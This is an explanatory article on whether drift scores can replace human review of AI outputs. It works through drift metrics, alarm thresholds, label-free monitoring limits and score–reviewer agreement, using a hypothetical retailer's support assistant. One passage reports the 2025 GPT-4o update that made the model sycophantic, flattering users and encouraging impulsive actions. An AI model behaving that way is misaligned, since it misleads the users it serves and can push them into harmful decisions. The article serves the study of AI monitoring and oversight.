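# Whether drift scores can replace human review of AI outputs

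## What a drift score measures and what human review does

An organisation that uses an AI system has to check that its outputs stay acceptable. Traditionally this is done by human review, in which a person reads outputs and judges them, before or after they take effect. Human review is slow and expensive, so many organisations also compute drift scores. A drift score measures how far a system's outputs or inputs are from a chosen reference, and software can compute it cheaply for every output. After some months of good scores, a manager may reasonably ask whether people still need to read outputs, which depends on what the score measures and what the review was for.

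Many monitoring tools exist, but tests of them are less common. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 94 sources on the subject. Of the 78 that presented an approach or a tool, 45 gave no formal evaluation, 24 reported offline or controlled tests, and nine reported an evaluation in live production.

Suppose a retailer runs a customer-support assistant, built on a large language model (LLM), that produces 100,000 answers a month. The retailer has a specification, which is a written statement of how the assistant should behave. It says that the assistant must confirm a customer's identity before issuing a refund, must not refund more than $100 without approval, and must take what it tells customers about returns from the company's policy page. (*Demystifying evals for AI agents*, by the AI developer Anthropic, sketches an automated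 test with much the same requirements.) An output is a violation if careful human review would find that it breaks the specification. Suppose also that 1% of the answers are violations, which makes 1,000 violations and 99,000 acceptable answers a month, and that nobody at the retailer knows this figure in advance.

### What the score compares outputs with

The retailer could save the answers from March and compare every later month with them. The open-source monitoring tool Evidently works this way. The user supplies a reference dataset and a current one, and the tool measures how much their distributions differ. How it calculates the "drift score" depends on the type and amount of data. For columns of numbers or categories, the default score is a p-value if the reference dataset has up to 1,000 observations, and 0.05 or less counts as drift. Above 1,000 observations, the default is a distance,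 and 0.1 or more counts as drift. A low score can therefore indicate drift when the reference dataset is small but stability when it is large. For raw text, the tool trains a classifier to tell old samples from new ones and scores how well it separates them, with 0.5 being no better than guessing.

Other tools compare simpler features. IBM's *Output metadata drift evaluation metric* tracks the lengths of an LLM's outputs in characters, words, tokens and sentences, and gives a score from 0 (best) to 1. If the assistant began to promise refunds it could not give, in answers of the usual length, this score would hardly change. Naveed and colleagues point out that the same computed metric can support different conclusions under different baselines. If 1% of the March answers were violations, a comparison with March treats that 1% as normal.

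A drift score can also measure how far a system's answer is from a reference answer that an expert has written or approved. In *Response drift across frontier large language models*, Aledhari, Aledhari and colleagues (2026) had 47 people rate ten models' answers to 62 questions against such answers, on a scale from 1 to 5. They converted each rating into a deviation of (5 − rating)/4, so that a 5 gives 0% and a 1 gives 100%. The models' average deviations ranged from 47.0% to 80.5%. They call this deviation "response drift", although it involves no comparison over time. They also warn that a high deviation does not necessarily mean low quality, because an open question can have several good answers.

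The retailer could instead grade each answer against the specification itself. Ordinary code can check some rules, such as one requiring an identity check before a refund. Other rules need an LLM judge, a language model that grades another model's outputs. *TRACE* (2026), a benchmark for coordination between human and AI controllers, applies this idea strictly. It allows the label "constraint drift" only on records that contain a step that violates a constraint. This kind of score can be bad on the first day of service because it doesn't depend on a comparison with past answers.

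### Changed data, changed correctness and deviation

The word "drift" also covers different events. Data drift is a change in the distribution of inputs or outputs, whether or not quality changes. Concept drift is a change in which output is correct for a given input. Both differ from deviation from the specification, and each of the three can happen without the other two.

Before Christmas, delivery questions rise from a fifth of the retailer's messages to half. The assistant handles them as well as before, so only the data have changed. A medical example is less clear-cut. *Identifying and understanding significant change due to drift when assessing AI models* (Rotalinti, Ordish and colleagues, 2026) reports the views of an expert group that the UK medicines regulator convened. According to the paper, when the mix of patients shifts, a model may still rank patients correctly by risk, but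 the number above the treatment threshold can change substantially.

In January the retailer shortens its return window from 30 days to 14, and nobody updates the specification or the policy page. Customers ask the same questions and get the same answers, which still conform to the specification, but the answers about the return window are now wrong. Rotalinti and colleagues describe a clinical counterpart in which a revised diagnostic guideline changes which patients count as having a disease, though the patients themselves have not changed.

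Suppose that since its launch the assistant has issued a few hundred refunds a month without checking identity. Because the questions, answers and rules have not changed, a score that compares this month with any earlier month will be close to zero while the violations continue.

Real incidents usually involve more than one kind of drift. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made its GPT-4o model noticeably more sycophantic. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) acknowledges that the company's Model Spec, its written account of intended behaviour, explicitly discourages sycophancy. The outputs had changed and moved away from the specification, while the standard for a good answer had stayed the same.

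### What reviewers do

Reviewers can estimate the violation rate by reading a random sample of the retailer's answers. In a sample of 1,000, they should expect to find about ten violations. Finding exactly ten would give a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.5% to 1.8%, or between 480 and 1,830 violations a month. That range is wide, but it comes from directly observing violations, which are what the retailer cares about.

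Stopping individual bad answers takes much more work. The same audit catches ten violations and misses the other 990. To stop them all, someone would have to read every answer before it went out. At two minutes each, this would take about 3,300 hours a month, or some 21 full-time staff.

People who read outputs also notice failures that nobody had thought to specify. In *Who Validates the Validators?* (2024), participants graded LLM outputs while setting up automatic checks, and several wanted to add criteria when they saw new types of bad output. They needed criteria to grade the outputs but had to start grading to work out what those criteria were. The paper calls this "criteria drift". *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs* (2024) also reports that people refined and added criteria, but leaves open how much of this was a genuine change in standards rather than a reaction to the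 particular outputs on the screen.

In the GPT-4o incident, the specification already covered sycophancy, but no deployment evaluation tracked it. Offline evaluations and tests with a small group of users looked good, while some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off. The testers had noticed something that the metrics missed, but OpenAI gave the metrics more weight and launched the update. It later called that the wrong decision.

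Finally, reviewers are accountable for decisions. A customer who disputes a refused refund may want a person who can explain the refusal and take responsibility for it. *Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023) lists error correction as one of several groups of roles for humans, along with justification, dignity and accountability.

### Ways of reading less

"Replacing review with a score" can mean at least three different policies, and the retailer would run a different risk under each.

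Under rate estimation, the retailer stops drawing a monthly audit sample and instead reports a violation rate calculated from the drift scores. Errors on single answers do limited damage if the retailer knows how often the score errs in each direction and corrects for it. Customers lose little direct protection because the audit would not have stopped most violations.

In triage, reviewers read only the answers with bad drift scores, and the rest go out without a human check. Every violation the score misses therefore reaches a customer.

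When a drift score is used as an alarm, it determines only when people review outputs. Reviewers do other work until the score crosses a threshold, and then they investigate. *Nautilus Compass* (2026), a system for detecting when a deployed LLM agent departs from its intended persona, includes such an alarm, which sorts a continuous score into three bands. A prompt counts as aligned if it scores above 0.05. The user gets an alert if the score is below −0.032 or the prompt closely matches any single example of an unwanted pattern. Scores in between are neutral and do not trigger an alert on their own. Users then label alerts as true or false positives, and the system shows them borderline cases first. A high score is good here, the reverse of IBM's scheme. The retailer's risk in using an alarm is that a failure might not move the score, and then nobody would review the outputs.

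In practice, teams tend to mix these policies. In one guide, Anthropic recommends calibrating LLM judges closely against human experts and says occasional human review is enough once the grading system is robust. It also advises teams to read a sample of transcripts every week.

### How well a score matches reviewers

Any of these policies requires measuring how closely the score and the reviewers agree. *DART* (2026), a paper on a training method for language models, includes a comparison of this kind. An LLM judge and two human annotators examined 200 cases for "harm drift", a shift towards harm in a model's explanations. The humans' consensus was that 102 cases showed it. The judge flagged 82 of those and missed 20. It flagged 15 of the other 98 cases and passed 83.

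In this sample, sensitivity, the share of violations that the score flags, is 82/102, or 80%. Specificity, the share of acceptable outputs that it leaves unflagged, is 83/98, or 85%. The base rate, the share of all examined outputs that are violations, is 102/200, or 51%.

The judge and the humans gave the same label in 165 of the 200 cases, an agreement of 82.5%. Some of that would arise by luck. The judge flagged 97 cases and the humans 102, and two parties handing out labels at random with those frequencies would agree about half the time. Cohen's kappa removes the luck:

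κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa here is (0.825 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50), or 0.65. A kappa of 0 means agreement no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. This version of kappa applies to pairs of raters. For three or more, *TRACE* uses a related measure, Fleiss' kappa.

The correction matters a lot when violations are rare. A score that passed every one of the retailer's answers would agree with perfect reviewers 99% of the time, but its sensitivity and kappa would both be zero. The base rate also affects how useful a fairly good score is. The table illustrates this by applying the judge's sensitivity and specificity to the support assistant, though a judge's error rates on one task may not carry over to another.

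| | *DART* sample | Support assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs examined | 200 | 100,000 |
| Base rate | 51% | 1% |
| Violations flagged | 82 | 804 |
| Violations missed | 20 | 196 |
| Acceptable outputs flagged | 15 | 15,153 |
| Acceptable outputs passed | 83 | 83,847 |
| Share of flagged outputs that are violations | 85% | 5% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.65 | 0.08 |

With the same sensitivity and specificity, kappa falls from 0.65 to 0.08, and 19 out of 20 flags are false alarms. Yet triage with this score would let reviewers skip 84,043 answers, of which 196 (0.23%) would be violations. Whether the retailer should accept that depends on how much harm each missed violation does, which kappa does not measure.

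### The argument for substitution

The case for letting a good score reduce human review rests on five premises:

1. The score measures deviation from what the organisation intended, and not mere change.
2. Human review is the right standard for judging the score, and the organisation can either spare the other work that reviewers do or keep it going by other means.
3. The score agrees with reviewers well enough.
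4. The outputs that the score passes contain violations at a known and tolerable rate.
5. All of this stays true once people rely on the score.

The policies depend on these premises to different degrees. An alarm depends heavily on premise 1, because the score has to move when violations become more common and should stay steady when customers merely ask about something new. For rate estimation, premise 3 has to mean that the retailer knows the score's sensitivity and specificity on its own traffic. A general impression that the score and the reviewers mostly agree is not enough. Triage requires premise 4, because it leaves individual answers permanently unread.

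Premise 2 has two parts, and one could be true without the other. Reviewers might be an excellent standard for whether an answer breaks the refund rules and still do other things that no score takes over, such as noticing a new kind of failure. Premise 5 concerns time, because the retailer would establish the other four premises during a trial, while people were still reading answers, and then depend on them later, when people read much less.

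## Scores based on a change in the distribution of inputs or outputs

The drift scores that take the least work compare recent data with earlier data, without anyone judging whether an answer was right. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (Naveed, Barnett and colleagues, 2025) explains that monitoring teams use drift as a stand-in for performance because correct labels are often unavailable while a system is running. For the retailer, this works only if data from the months with more bad answers also differ from data from the other months. These scores therefore depend heavily on premise 1, that the score measures more than change.

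### Four measures of change

Suppose the retailer sorts the assistant's answers by length. In March, 50% were short, 30% medium and 20% long. In April, the shares were 40%, 35% and 25%.

The population stability index (PSI) turns this shift into one number. For each bin (here, each length group), the user takes the new share q minus the old share p, multiplies the difference by the natural logarithm of q/p, and adds up the results:

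PSI = Σ (q − p) × ln(q/p)

| Length | March (p) | April (q) | q − p | ln(q/p) | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 0.50 | 0.40 | −0.10 | −0.223 | 0.0223 |
| Medium | 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.05 | 0.154 | 0.0077 |
| Long | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.05 | 0.223 | 0.0112 |

The total is 0.041. Rises and falls cannot cancel out, because q − p and ln(q/p) always have the same sign. The result depends on where the user draws the bins. A change within a bin does not affect the index, and a bin that is empty in only one of the months makes the index infinite unless the software replaces the zero with a small number.

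The Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) statistic needs no bins. It is the largest gap, across all values, between the shares of the two datasets that lie at or below the same value. The three length groups give a rough estimate. Short answers made up 50% in March and 40% in April, a gap of 0.10. Short and medium answers together made up 80% and 75%, a gap of 0.05, so the estimated KS statistic is 0.10. The statistic applies to one column of numbers at a time, so a tool that monitors 20 columns has to run 20 tests.

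Jensen–Shannon divergence compares each month with the average of the two, which here has shares m of 0.45, 0.325 and 0.225. The user calculates Σ p × ln(p/m) for March, does the same for April with q in place of p, and takes the mean of the two results. This gives 0.005 on a scale from 0 for identical distributions to about 0.69 for distributions with no overlap. An empty bin is not a problem, because the average is above zero wherever either month has data. Some software reports the square root instead, which is 0.07. The same shift can score 0.041, 0.10, 0.005 or 0.07 depending on the measure, so a cut-off that suits one measure may be useless for another.

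Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) can handle many columns at once, including the long lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text. It starts from a kernel, a function that gives the similarity of two data points. Tan, Shih and colleagues (2025), in *Flexible and Efficient Drift Detection without Labels*, use k(x, y) = exp(−‖x − y‖²/2σ²). This equals 1 for identical points and falls towards 0 as they move apart, at a speed that depends on σ. The squared MMD is:

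average similarity within the old data + average similarity within the new data − 2 × average similarity between old and new

If both datasets come from the same distribution, points are about as similar across the datasets as within them, and the squared MMD is close to zero. By contrast, with old values of 0 and 1, new values of 2 and 3, and σ = 1, the similarity within each pair is 0.607 and the average similarity between the pairs is 0.222, so the squared MMD is 0.77. MMD takes a lot of computation on large datasets, since two months of 100,000 answers each require 10 billion comparisons between the months alone.

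### Where the cut-offs come from

Users commonly read a PSI below 0.1 as stable and a PSI above 0.2 or 0.25 as a major shift. These cut-offs are conventions from the credit industry, where lenders use the index to check whether new applicants still resemble the people whose records they used to build a scoring model. In *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth*, Solozobov (2026) describes 0.2 as the typical threshold in financial services and says such thresholds lack theoretical grounding and known error rates.

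The error rate of a fixed PSI cut-off varies with sample size, because random samples differ by chance, and differ more when they are small. If nothing has changed, the PSI for two samples of n answers each, sorted into B bins, roughly follows a chi-squared distribution with B − 1 degrees of freedom, multiplied by 2/n. The table shows the values that the PSI would exceed 5% of the time by chance alone.

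| Answers in each month | PSI with ten bins | KS statistic |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.34 | 0.19 |
| 1,000 | 0.034 | 0.061 |
| 100,000 | 0.00034 | 0.0061 |

With 100 answers a month, the PSI would exceed 0.1 in about five months out of six even if nothing had changed. With 100,000, chance would practically never push it that high, but a cut-off of 0.1 can miss large increases in rare failures. Suppose one bin contained all of the retailer's violations and nothing else. If violations doubled from 1% to 2% of answers, the PSI would be only 0.007. Violations would have to rise to about 6.3% before the PSI reached 0.1, and real bins separate violations from acceptable answers far less cleanly than this.

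### Setting an alarm

To get a known false-alarm rate, the retailer has to base the cut-off on its own scores from periods when nothing was wrong. It can calculate the score for many pairs of periods in which audits found no change in quality, then set the cut-off so that only 5% of those scores exceed it.

When there is little past data, the software can use a permutation test. It pools the old and new data, splits them at random into two groups, calculates the drift score between the groups, and repeats this perhaps 1,000 times. If few random splits score as high as the actual split between old and new data, chance is a poor explanation for the actual score. However, random splits understate how much scores normally vary if ordinary days differ from one another, as weekends and weekdays do in customer support.

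Permutation tests are slow with MMD. Tan and colleagues at American Express reduce the computation by splitting the data into batches. They measure the distance from each batch of training data to a batch of reference data and to a batch of new data. They then use a paired t-test to check whether the two sets of distances differ on average. By their formulas, using 50 batches takes about 1/50,000 of the computation of a test with 1,000 permutations. In their simulations, batching also detected more drift than permutation testing given the same limited computing time.

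Repeated checks create false alarms. At a 5% false-alarm rate, daily checks of one score produce about 18 false alarms a year. If the retailer monitors 20 unrelated columns, at least one false alarm occurs on 64% of days. The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% by the number of tests, which gives each column a false-alarm rate of 0.25%, but smaller shifts then go undetected.

Control charts, which manufacturers have long used on production lines, are designed for checks repeated over time. The simplest chart raises an alarm when one day's score is more than three standard deviations above its usual mean. A CUSUM (cumulative sum) chart also accumulates smaller excesses. If z is the day's score, in standard deviations above the mean, a common version is:

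S(today) = max(0, S(yesterday) + z − 0.5), with an alarm when S exceeds 5

On ordinary days z averages zero, so subtracting 0.5 tends to bring the sum back down. If the score settles one standard deviation above its mean, the sum grows by about 0.5 a day and triggers an alarm after about ten days. The three-standard-deviation rule would take 44 days on average to catch the same shift, and it gives slightly more false alarms, about one every 740 days against one every 930 for CUSUM. These figures assume independent, normally distributed scores, but PSI values have a long upper tail, so the retailer would need to check the false-alarm rate on its own ordinary days.

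Naveed and colleagues reviewed 94 sources, 15 of which reported problems with alert quality or thresholds. They warn that adding monitors, or making them more sensitive, often increases manual investigation without improving the response. They advise teams to set a threshold using data from one period and validate it on data from a later one.

Even a well-calibrated alarm will go off for harmless changes. Its false-alarm rate is known only for periods when the data did not change, and in large datasets tiny changes are enough to trigger it. *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (Solozobov, 2026) cites a study of deployed supply-chain models by Eck and colleagues, in which all the KS tests were highly significant but none of the results was operationally meaningful.

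### Why a score of zero can hide wrong answers

In the earlier example of the retailer's Christmas rush, delivery questions rise from a fifth of messages to half. With two bins, one for delivery questions and one for everything else, the PSI is 0.42. This is far above every customary cut-off, even though the answers are as good as before.

In January, the return window fell from 30 days to 14. If 8,000 of that month's 100,000 answers still tell customers they have 30 days, all 8,000 are wrong. But the questions and answers are the same as before the cut, so apart from sampling noise, the PSI, KS statistic, Jensen–Shannon divergence and MMD would all be zero.

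Probability notation shows why no better formula would help. Let X be everything the monitor can see, here a customer's message and the assistant's answer, and let Y be whether the answer is right. Their joint distribution splits into two factors:

P(X, Y) = P(X) × P(Y|X)

P(X) is the distribution of messages and answers, and P(Y|X) is the probability that a given answer to a given message is right. At Christmas P(X) changes while P(Y|X) stays the same, and in January the reverse happens. Tan and colleagues note that a method without labels can detect drift only if P(X) changes, whether or not P(Y|X) also changes.

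If two retailers have identical traffic and one has just changed its return policy, a label-free monitor receives data from the same distribution at both, so it must raise an alarm with the same probability at both. A monitor calibrated to give false alarms 5% of the time will therefore detect the policy change 5% of the time, however much data it has and however sophisticated it is.

The same reasoning limits how well any method can estimate accuracy without labels. If 99% of answers are right at one retailer and 91% at the other, a method that uses only X must give both the same estimate on average. An estimate of 95% minimizes the larger of the two errors, but it is still off by four percentage points at each retailer.

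Solozobov demonstrated this blind spot on 1.37 million loans from the lending platform Lending Club, spanning 11 years. He altered the borrowers' features in one scenario, the features and outcomes together in a second, and only the outcomes in a third. Four monitors tracked the features, the model's scores, the entropy of its predictions and its confidence. Altering the features raised the PSI by as much as 1.84 for features and 0.92 for scores. Altering only the outcomes did not change any metric in any period. This result was guaranteed because none of the monitors uses outcomes, so the experiment illustrates the proof rather than adding evidence for it. The monitors also could not distinguish the first two scenarios, which changed the features identically and differed only in outcomes. Even when such a score changes, its size does not measure how much correctness has changed.

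Solozobov also combined the monitors for the loan data into one severity score and kept the reference period fixed. In the later years, natural drift alone pushed this score to its maximum, so it could no longer rise in response to the injected changes, although they were still detectable in the raw metrics.

His companion paper reports the same pattern in about 590,000 card and online transactions. Composite monitoring caught every injected drift that changed the features and missed the drift that left them unchanged. Solozobov points out that fraudsters have a reason to produce the second type, because they want their transactions to resemble legitimate ones.

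### Assumptions that make accuracy estimable

Label-free methods can estimate accuracy if the user assumes something about P(Y|X). One common assumption is that the model's confidence matches its accuracy, so if it is 95% confident in each of 1,000 predictions, about 950 should be correct. The monitoring tool NannyML estimates performance this way. Solozobov warns that the estimate is typically too optimistic after concept drift, because confidence no longer matches accuracy. In January, the assistant would be as confident about the 30-day window as it was in December.

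Another option is to assume that P(Y|X) has not changed at all. The error rate then cannot change by more than the total variation distance between the old and new input distributions. This distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to any one event, and "the answer is wrong" is such an event once the rule for a right answer is fixed. *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels* (Nguyen, Shui and colleagues, 2025) uses this bound in one of its proofs.

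For the retailer, the bound is too loose to be useful. The total variation distance between the March and April answer lengths is 0.10, and the distance between the full texts can only be the same or larger. If 1% of answers were wrong in March, the upper limit on the April error rate is therefore at least 11%. Guaranteeing a rate of no more than 2% would require a distance of 0.01 or less between the full texts. Verifying this is impractical because the computation needed to calculate total variation grows exponentially with the number of columns.

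Tan and colleagues consider a company that has run many drift checks with labelled data, finds this unsustainable and switches to unlabelled data. They propose using the results of the earlier checks to inform the later ones. The company can learn from those results which changes in its data tended to matter, but it must still assume that the rule linking inputs to correct labels has not changed since labelling stopped, because the earlier results cannot reveal such a change.

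### Looking only for harmful shifts

The best reply to these objections is D3M (Disagreement-Driven Deterioration Monitoring), which Nguyen and colleagues developed to try to solve the Christmas problem while still assuming a fixed rule. D3M aims to raise an alarm when a shift makes a classifier less accurate, but not otherwise.

It relies on disagreement between models. Suppose several models all perform well on the original data. On similar new inputs they should mostly agree, since each is mostly right. On unfamiliar inputs the original data may not settle which model is right, and wherever two of them disagree at least one must be wrong. D3M works in three steps:

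1. **Training.** Engineers train a classifier whose last layer gives a probability distribution over the scores for each class instead of a single set of scores. The average determines the classifier's normal prediction, and random draws provide alternative predictions.
2. **Calibration.** The software takes a batch of held-out inputs from the original distribution and draws many alternative sets of predictions. It records the highest rate at which any set disagrees with the normal predictions. Repeating this on many batches shows how much disagreement is usual.
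3. **Deployment.** The software calculates the same maximum for a batch of new inputs and raises an alarm if it reaches, say, the 90th percentile of the calibration values.

For example, if the most contrary set of predictions differs from the normal ones on 5 of 50 new inputs, the maximum disagreement is 10%. If the 90th percentile in calibration was 14%, the method raises no alarm. The last step does not need labels or the original training data.

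The paper proves guarantees for an idealised version of D3M that handles two classes and can search through every model with a low enough error on the original data. When a shift is harmless in the paper's sense, meaning that no such model disagrees with the deployed one more than before, the false-alarm rate is at most:

α + (1 − α) × O(exp(−nε₀² + d))

Here α is the chosen false-alarm rate, n is the number of training examples, ε₀ is a safety margin for error, and d measures how flexible the class of models is. The second term is negligible only when nε₀² is much larger than d. That is plausible for simple models, but for a large neural network the bound may guarantee nothing. The idealised method detects a harmful shift with high probability given enough new inputs, and it needs fewer inputs when the harm is greater.

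More data does not improve detection if the alternative models already disagreed with the deployed one as much on the old data as on the new. The detection rate then stays around the false-alarm rate. Nguyen and colleagues suggest training a more accurate classifier from the start, which leaves less room for such disagreement. The practical version of D3M replaces the full search with random draws, so the guarantees do not strictly apply to it.

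The team compared D3M with other methods on three datasets in which accuracy was known to fall. In one, a heart-disease model was applied to patients from different hospitals. Another, CIFAR-10.1, is a newer set of test photographs for a standard image-recognition task, chosen in a subtly different way. The third, Camelyon17, contains images of lymph-node tissue from hospitals that stain and scan their slides differently. The table shows the share of tests in which each method detected the problem from 50 inputs, with α set at 10%.

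| Method | Heart disease | CIFAR-10.1 | Camelyon17 |
|---|---|---|---|
| D3M | 69% | 74% | 99% |
| Detectron (also uses disagreement) | 82% | 83% | 96% |
| MMD with a learned kernel | 27% | 5% | 69% |
| Classifier that separates old from new data | 98% | 4% | 59% |

On CIFAR-10.1, MMD and the separating classifier did no better than chance, although accuracy had fallen. So a shift can lower accuracy and still be too subtle for a change score to detect in 50 inputs. Detectron beat D3M on two of the datasets, but it needs the training data and further training during deployment. D3M's detection rate varied widely on the heart disease data, with a standard deviation of 33 percentage points across ten runs.

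Because every shift in that table was harmful, a method that raised an alarm at any change would have scored perfectly. Hospital records provided a better test of whether D3M ignores harmless shifts. The researchers trained a model on data from before 2018 to predict whether patients would die within 14 days, then followed it in half-year periods. Its performance barely fell, and D3M gave few false alarms compared with the other methods. They then trained a model on patients aged 18 to 52 and tested it on groups with a growing share of other ages. Performance dropped clearly, and all the methods detected the drop, including those that look for any change, so D3M's advantage on these records was in avoiding false alarms.

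D3M would be harder to apply to the support assistant, because it compares choices between fixed classes and two good answers to a customer almost never use the same words. The retailer could use D3M for a narrower decision, such as whether to approve a refund, but only with a model whose last layer it can train.

More importantly, D3M would miss the January policy change. The proof that links disagreement to errors assumes that each input has the same correct label in training and deployment. If all versions of a model learned that customers have 30 days, they will still agree on 30 days after the change.

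Naveed and colleagues found that feature drift was among the properties monitored most often in their 94 sources, while concept drift was monitored in only two. They recommend checking proxy scores against expert review or delayed labels on a sample that includes cases the scores did not flag.

A small sample would be enough for the retailer to catch the January failure. About 9% of its answers are now wrong, including the usual 1%. If reviewers read 100 random answers and treat four or more errors as an alarm, they will detect the change about 98% of the time, with a false-alarm rate of about 2%. At two minutes an answer, this takes less than three and a half hours. The reviewers do need to know about the new policy, because if they check answers against the old page, they will miss the errors too.

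## Scores based on distance from reference answers or earlier behaviour

A distribution-based score cannot show that the retailer's assistant is giving wrong answers about the return window, because it does not compare them with a right answer. The retailer could instead write a reference answer to each common question and measure how far the assistant's answer is from it. To avoid that expense, it could compare the assistant's answers with the assistant's earlier ones. Both methods need a measure of distance between texts, and they work only if a larger distance means a worse answer.

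### Edit distance and embedding similarity

Edit distance is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one text into another. Software can count these edits in characters or words. Dividing the distance by the length of the longer text gives a score from 0 (identical) to 1.

Embedding similarity aims to compare meanings. An embedding model converts each text into a vector, which is a long list of numbers, and gives similar vectors to texts with similar meanings. The usual comparison is cosine similarity:

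cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (‖a‖ × ‖b‖)

Here a · b is the sum of the products of corresponding entries, and ‖a‖ and ‖b‖ are the vectors' lengths. Vectors that point in the same direction score 1, and vectors at right angles score 0.

The simplest kind of vector counts how often each word occurs. It is cruder than a learned embedding but easy to check by hand. For example, if the reference answer is "We do not refund items after 14 days", the vector has a count of one for each of the eight words.

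| Assistant's answer | Correct? | Word edits needed | Cosine similarity of word counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| You have two weeks to claim a refund. | Yes | 8 | 0.13 |
| We do not refund items after 44 days. | No | 1 | 0.88 |
| We do refund items after 14 days. | No | 1 | 0.94 |

The correct answer shares only the word "refund" with the reference, so it has the worst score on both measures. Any cut-off that accepts it also accepts the two wrong answers. A wrong digit affects the score even less in a longer text. If one word changes in an answer of 100 different words, the cosine similarity is still 0.99.

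Learned embeddings solve part of this problem. They usually place "two weeks" near "14 days", so the correct answer would score much better than 0.13. They help less with the wrong answers, which are about the same subject as the reference and use nearly the same words. The retailer can test its embedding model by taking 50 approved answers and making two versions of each, one harmlessly reworded and one with a changed digit or a missing "not". If the scores of the two sets overlap heavily, no cut-off will separate them.

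### Similarity scores and human ratings

Aledhari and colleagues also tested how well automated similarity follows human judgement, using 29,140 ratings by 47 people from their study of "response drift". An expert had written one reference answer for each question, usually 150 to 400 words long, and at least two other experts had reviewed it. Raters gave an answer a 5 if it captured all the key elements of the reference, and a 1 if it was irrelevant, incorrect or a refusal. The researchers converted the ratings into deviations, where higher is worse, and averaged them across the 47 raters for each combination of model and question.

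Two models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, had average deviations below 50%, while the other eight were all above 77%.

Software also compared the answers with the references on embeddings, shared words, length, parts of speech and sentiment. A composite of these measures explained 1.8% of the variance in human-rated deviation. Another measure, average similarity, explained 4.9%. ChatGPT had the second-highest composite similarity of the ten models, slightly above Gemini, but the raters put its deviation 31 percentage points higher than Gemini's.

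The direction of this weak relationship is unclear. Aledhari and colleagues report a positive correlation, which would mean that answers closer to the reference got slightly worse ratings. For embedding similarity, however, their other figures imply a negative correlation, because the two best-rated models had somewhat higher similarity than the other eight, and within each group higher similarity went with slightly lower deviation.

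The researchers also trained several models to predict deviation from seven text features. They used cross-validation, which repeatedly fits a model to most of the data and tests it on the rest. They measured success as:

R² = 1 − (squared error of the predictions / squared error of always guessing the average)

A constant guess therefore scores about 0. Linear regression scored −0.07, gradient-boosted trees −0.30 and a small neural network −0.54, all worse than the constant guess. A random forest did best, but its score of −0.02 ± 0.14 was indistinguishable from the constant guess. The same features predicted whether an answer came from one of the two better models with about 80% accuracy. But eight of the ten models were in the worse group, so always guessing that group would also be right 80% of the time.

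Safety questions were a partial exception. When the researchers trained a random forest on the other five subject areas and tested it on safety, R² was 0.26, compared with at most 0.05 for any other area. They suggest that refusals and hedging show up in the wording. Similarity may therefore be more useful for detecting failures that involve stock phrases.

The study is limited as a test of drift scores because its human ratings also measure distance from a single reference. It therefore compares two ways of measuring that distance and does not show how either relates to quality.

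The raters had also collected the answers themselves, putting all 62 questions to all ten models through their public websites. They then apparently rated their own collections, with the models' names removed. They may have remembered some answers or recognised a model's style, which could have widened the gap between the models they liked and the rest. Because each rater collected answers separately, the 47 raters were probably rating 47 different answers from the same model to the same question. The correlations use averages over those answers, so they do not show whether similarity could identify a single bad answer, as triage requires.

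Finally, differences between models accounted for over half of the variance in the averaged deviations, but the retailer has one assistant and wants to know whether it is getting worse.

The results are good evidence against using generic similarity to one long reference in place of human ratings of open-ended answers. Aledhari and colleagues conclude more broadly that response drift is "accessible only through human-centred evaluation". Their experiments do not support this, because they did not test an LLM judge that had the reference and the raters' instructions. They also did not test short factual answers, where software could extract the number of days and check it.

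### The Agent Stability Index

*Agent Drift* (Rath, 2026) compares a system with its own early behaviour instead of with reference answers. Its Agent Stability Index (ASI) is for systems in which several LLM agents divide up a task. The index uses the first 20 interactions as the baseline and tracks how later behaviour differs on 12 measures in four groups.

| Group | Weight | Measures |
|---|---|---|
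| Response consistency | 0.30 | Embedding similarity of outputs; edit distance between chains of reasoning; gap between predicted and actual accuracy |
| Tool usage | 0.25 | Choice of tools; order of use; settings |
| Coordination | 0.25 | Agreement between agents; messages needed to hand over a task; agents keeping to their roles |
| Behavioural boundaries | 0.20 | Variation in output length; new kinds of error; rate of human intervention |

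The index is a weighted sum of group averages:

ASI = 0.30 × (responses) + 0.25 × (tools) + 0.25 × (coordination) + 0.20 × (boundaries)

Each measure runs from 0 to 1, with 1 for perfect stability. Rath does not explain how to convert measures with no upper limit, such as the number of messages, to this scale. The software calculates the index over rolling windows of 50 interactions and raises an alarm when the index is below 0.75 in three consecutive windows.

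Averaging makes it easy to miss a serious failure on a single measure. Each response measure counts for 0.10 of the index, each tool or coordination measure for 0.083 and each boundary measure for 0.067. If human interventions rose enough to take that measure from 1 to 0 while the other 11 stayed perfect, the index would be 0.93. Two measures could fall to zero without triggering an alarm if the rest stayed perfect. Even if every tool-usage measure fell to zero, the index would be exactly 0.75, which is not below the threshold.

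Requiring three consecutive low windows may also protect less against false alarms than it appears to. If each window starts one interaction after the previous one, three consecutive windows share 48 interactions, so one bad stretch can lower all three scores. If the windows do not overlap, an alarm needs at least 150 interactions after the baseline, and the median workflow in Rath's study had only 127 in total.

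The evidence for the index (ASI) comes from 847 simulated workflows in business automation, financial analysis and compliance. Rath set the ground truth through the simulation's parameters, including synthetic "expert" labels. Simulated systems with an ASI below 0.70 succeeded at 50.6% of tasks, compared with 87.3% for those above 0.85. These figures follow from assumptions about how agents deteriorate, and real agents might behave differently. If a team improved the order in which its agents call tools, the ASI would fall even though the results got better. Rath uses three cut-offs (0.85 for detectable drift, 0.75 for the alarm and 0.70 for selecting drift cases to classify) but gives no false-alarm rate for any of them.

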